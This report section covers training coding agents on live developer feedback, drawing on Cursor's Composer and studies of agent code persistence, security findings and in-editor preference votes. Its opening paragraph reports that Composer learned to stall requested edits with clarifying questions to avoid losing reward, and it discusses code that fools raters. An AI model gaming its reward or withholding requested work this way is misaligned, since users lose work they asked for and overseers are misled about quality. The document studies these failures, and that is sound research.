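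Cursor's agent, Composer, put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A neutral reward for making no suggestion is useful in autocomplete, where the developer can keep typing, but a neutral reward for making no edits lets an agent avoid work the user has requested.

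Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The argument works well for failures that users notice, such as an agent that keeps asking questions. It is much weaker for code that looks right but isn't, which also misled the raters in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. A user who misses a bug will keep the code and not complain, so the code will count as a success on both of Cursor's measures. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour, before many bugs appear.

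Companies now train larger models on live data too. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's editor, covering many kinds of interaction between developers, agents and code. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, according to Cursor's announcement.

### Persistence, bugs and security

Independent researchers have compared how long agents' code lasts with how many problems it causes. Their results show how misleading persistence could be as a reward, although none of the researchers evaluated Cursor's training.

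For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who agreed to share their logs. Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote reached a commit. The researchers also ran Semgrep, a program that looks for known patterns of insecure code, before and after each commit.

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that reached the commit | Security problems introduced per 1,000 lines |
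|---|---|---|
| People only | – | 0.12 |
| People and the agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent (at least 99%) | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Users kept the largest share of the agent's code in the sessions that introduced the most security problems. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may check less carefully when they leave all the coding to the agent. The sessions may also differ in the kind of software people were writing, so the table doesn't prove that less checking caused the extra problems. Whatever the cause, a reward for code that reaches a commit would favour the agent's work in the least secure sessions.

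The difference did not show up in users' complaints either. Claude Code users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was similar in all three groups.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code for longer, tracking lines added to 182 open-source projects over about a year. Other developers or agents changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines (an estimated 11% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 45% higher). But commits that fixed problems changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. Agents also introduced 51% more high-severity Semgrep findings per line than humans did. A reward based on persistence alone would miss most of these differences,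 especially if it measured persistence after only a few hours.

The result on bug fixes is uncertain because it depends on how researchers classify each commit's purpose. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated five published analyses on 215 other or overlapping projects. Using Xia and Miller's method, they also found no overall difference in persistence, but whether they found a higher rate of fixes depended on the classifier. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (kappa 0.38), while language models agreed with them about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. They report a kappa of 0.94, but on only 100 commits labelled by one author.

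The unit of measurement also matters. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of the same 215 projects, found that agents' lines were modified at a 17% lower rate than human ones when every pull request counted equally. Rahman and colleagues report that this advantage was not significant when every line counted equally. A company that rewards agents for code that persists must also choose a unit. Weighting every line equally gives a 1,000-line edit a hundred times the weight of a 10-line fix, which might encourage an agent to write more code than the task needs.

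Other evidence on bugs is more favourable to agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug and checked who had made the previous commit to the file. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. But this measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, and Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written. The previous commit may also have been unrelated to the bug. In the same study, the share of commits that fixed bugs rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points.

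Code review seems to help. Among the projects that Xia and Miller studied, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with a roughly 6% higher rate of later changes to agents' code, relative to human code. A company could therefore give more weight to edits that passed review, though a reviewer's approval, like a merge, does not guarantee that the code is correct.

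### Votes inside the editor

Showing developers two suggestions at once is a more direct way to learn which they prefer. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with an extension for the VS Code editor. Developers press Tab to accept the top suggestion or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. The extension randomises the order and waits until both suggestions are ready, so neither model gains from being faster or always appearing first. Because the same developer sees both suggestions at the same moment, their general readiness to accept suggestions can't favour either model.

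In three months, the researchers collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten models. The extension generated more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, so votes were rare. The median voter took seven seconds to choose, long enough to see which suggestion fit their plan but not to test unusual inputs.

The researchers ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking, but between −0.15 and 0.10 with three automated benchmarks. Preferences in chat thus seem to carry over to the editor better than benchmark scores do. However, the estimates are very rough because each comparison included at most ten models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.9.

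The kind of code people were writing may explain some of the difference. Only 18% of Copilot Arena's data involved designing algorithms, the main task in programming contests. Developers also often wanted code to fill a gap in an existing file, which happens in only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding requests.

Preferences varied more by task than by programming language. Chi and colleagues split the votes in several ways and counted how many of the 45 model pairs had win rates that changed by more than 16.6 percentage points.

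| Comparison | Pairs with a large change |
|---|---|
| Website and server code against algorithms | 14 of 45 |
| Long against short surrounding code | 8 of 45 |
| Filling a gap against continuing the code | 7 of 45 |
| Other languages against Python | 3 of 45 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. There are fewer than 50 algorithm votes per pair of models on average, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. But chance alone is unlikely to produce 14 large changes. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, did substantially worse against four other models on website and server code than on algorithms. A reward model trained on pooled votes would therefore need to learn that what makes a good suggestion depends on the task. Votes collected mostly on algorithms could be a poor guide to everyday development.

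### Votes after running the code

On BigCodeArena, voters can run both programs before choosing between them. Zhuo and colleagues collected more than 14,000 conversations over five months and kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and included executed code. They used these votes to create BigCodeReward, a test of how well AI models predict people's choices.

The models could choose either program or call a tie. They received the conversation and code, first without the output and then with it. The output could be text, an error log or a screenshot of a finished page. Most were general language models acting as judges, with no special training as reward models.

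| Judge | Without output | With output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Seeing the output raised accuracy for 13 of the 15 models, by between 2 and 9 points. Diagrams benefited most, with Qwen's accuracy rising from 56.4% to 76.5%. A diagram is hard to picture from the code that draws it. The paper says gains were smaller for problem solving than for games, but in its results the average gain was larger for problem solving (about 6.5 points, against 3 for games).

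The two InternVL3 models became less accurate overall when output was added, but they improved on problem solving, where much of the output is probably text. They may have had trouble with the screenshots, so developers shouldn't assume that adding output will help every judge.

Even when given the output, the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, failed to match the voters' choices about a third of the time. The judges saw only the program's first screen, while voters could click buttons and play the games. Zhuo and colleagues suggest using agents that try out the program before judging it.

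These results concern how well judges predict votes. The researchers did not train a policy with either version of the feedback, so it is unclear whether a reward that takes output into account would lead to better programs.

### Who the users are

HelpSteer3 required its programmers to have worked in software engineering, but live coding tools rarely check their users' experience. Copilot Arena recruited through open-source communities and the VS Code extension store, and compensated its users with free access to models. BigCodeArena's conversations came from more than 500 IP addresses, and its users' skills are mostly unknown, apart from those of 15 volunteer experts. The developers in SWE-chat had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish their sessions, so they are early adopters and don't represent programmers in general.

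Even a beginner usually knows better than an outside expert whether a suggestion matches what they were about to write, so acceptance is fairly good evidence of what the developer wanted. It is much weaker evidence that the code is secure or will work with unusual inputs. *Control Models* also describes research in which novices accepted one suggestion after another or got stuck debugging suggestions that did not quite fit their aims. They may have accepted suggestions because they were unsure what to do next.

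Heavy users can also dominate the data. If every suggestion counts equally, a developer who sees 1,000 suggestions a day has a hundred times the influence of one who sees ten. Companies could limit this by giving each developer the same total weight, though this makes training noisier. They could also compare reactions from newcomers to a project with those from its maintainers to see whether the groups disagree.

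Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work. Feedback from a single company would make the users' roles and coding conventions easier to identify. It could also come with test results, review decisions and later bug reports from the same projects, which would make it possible to find out which accepted edits were wrong.
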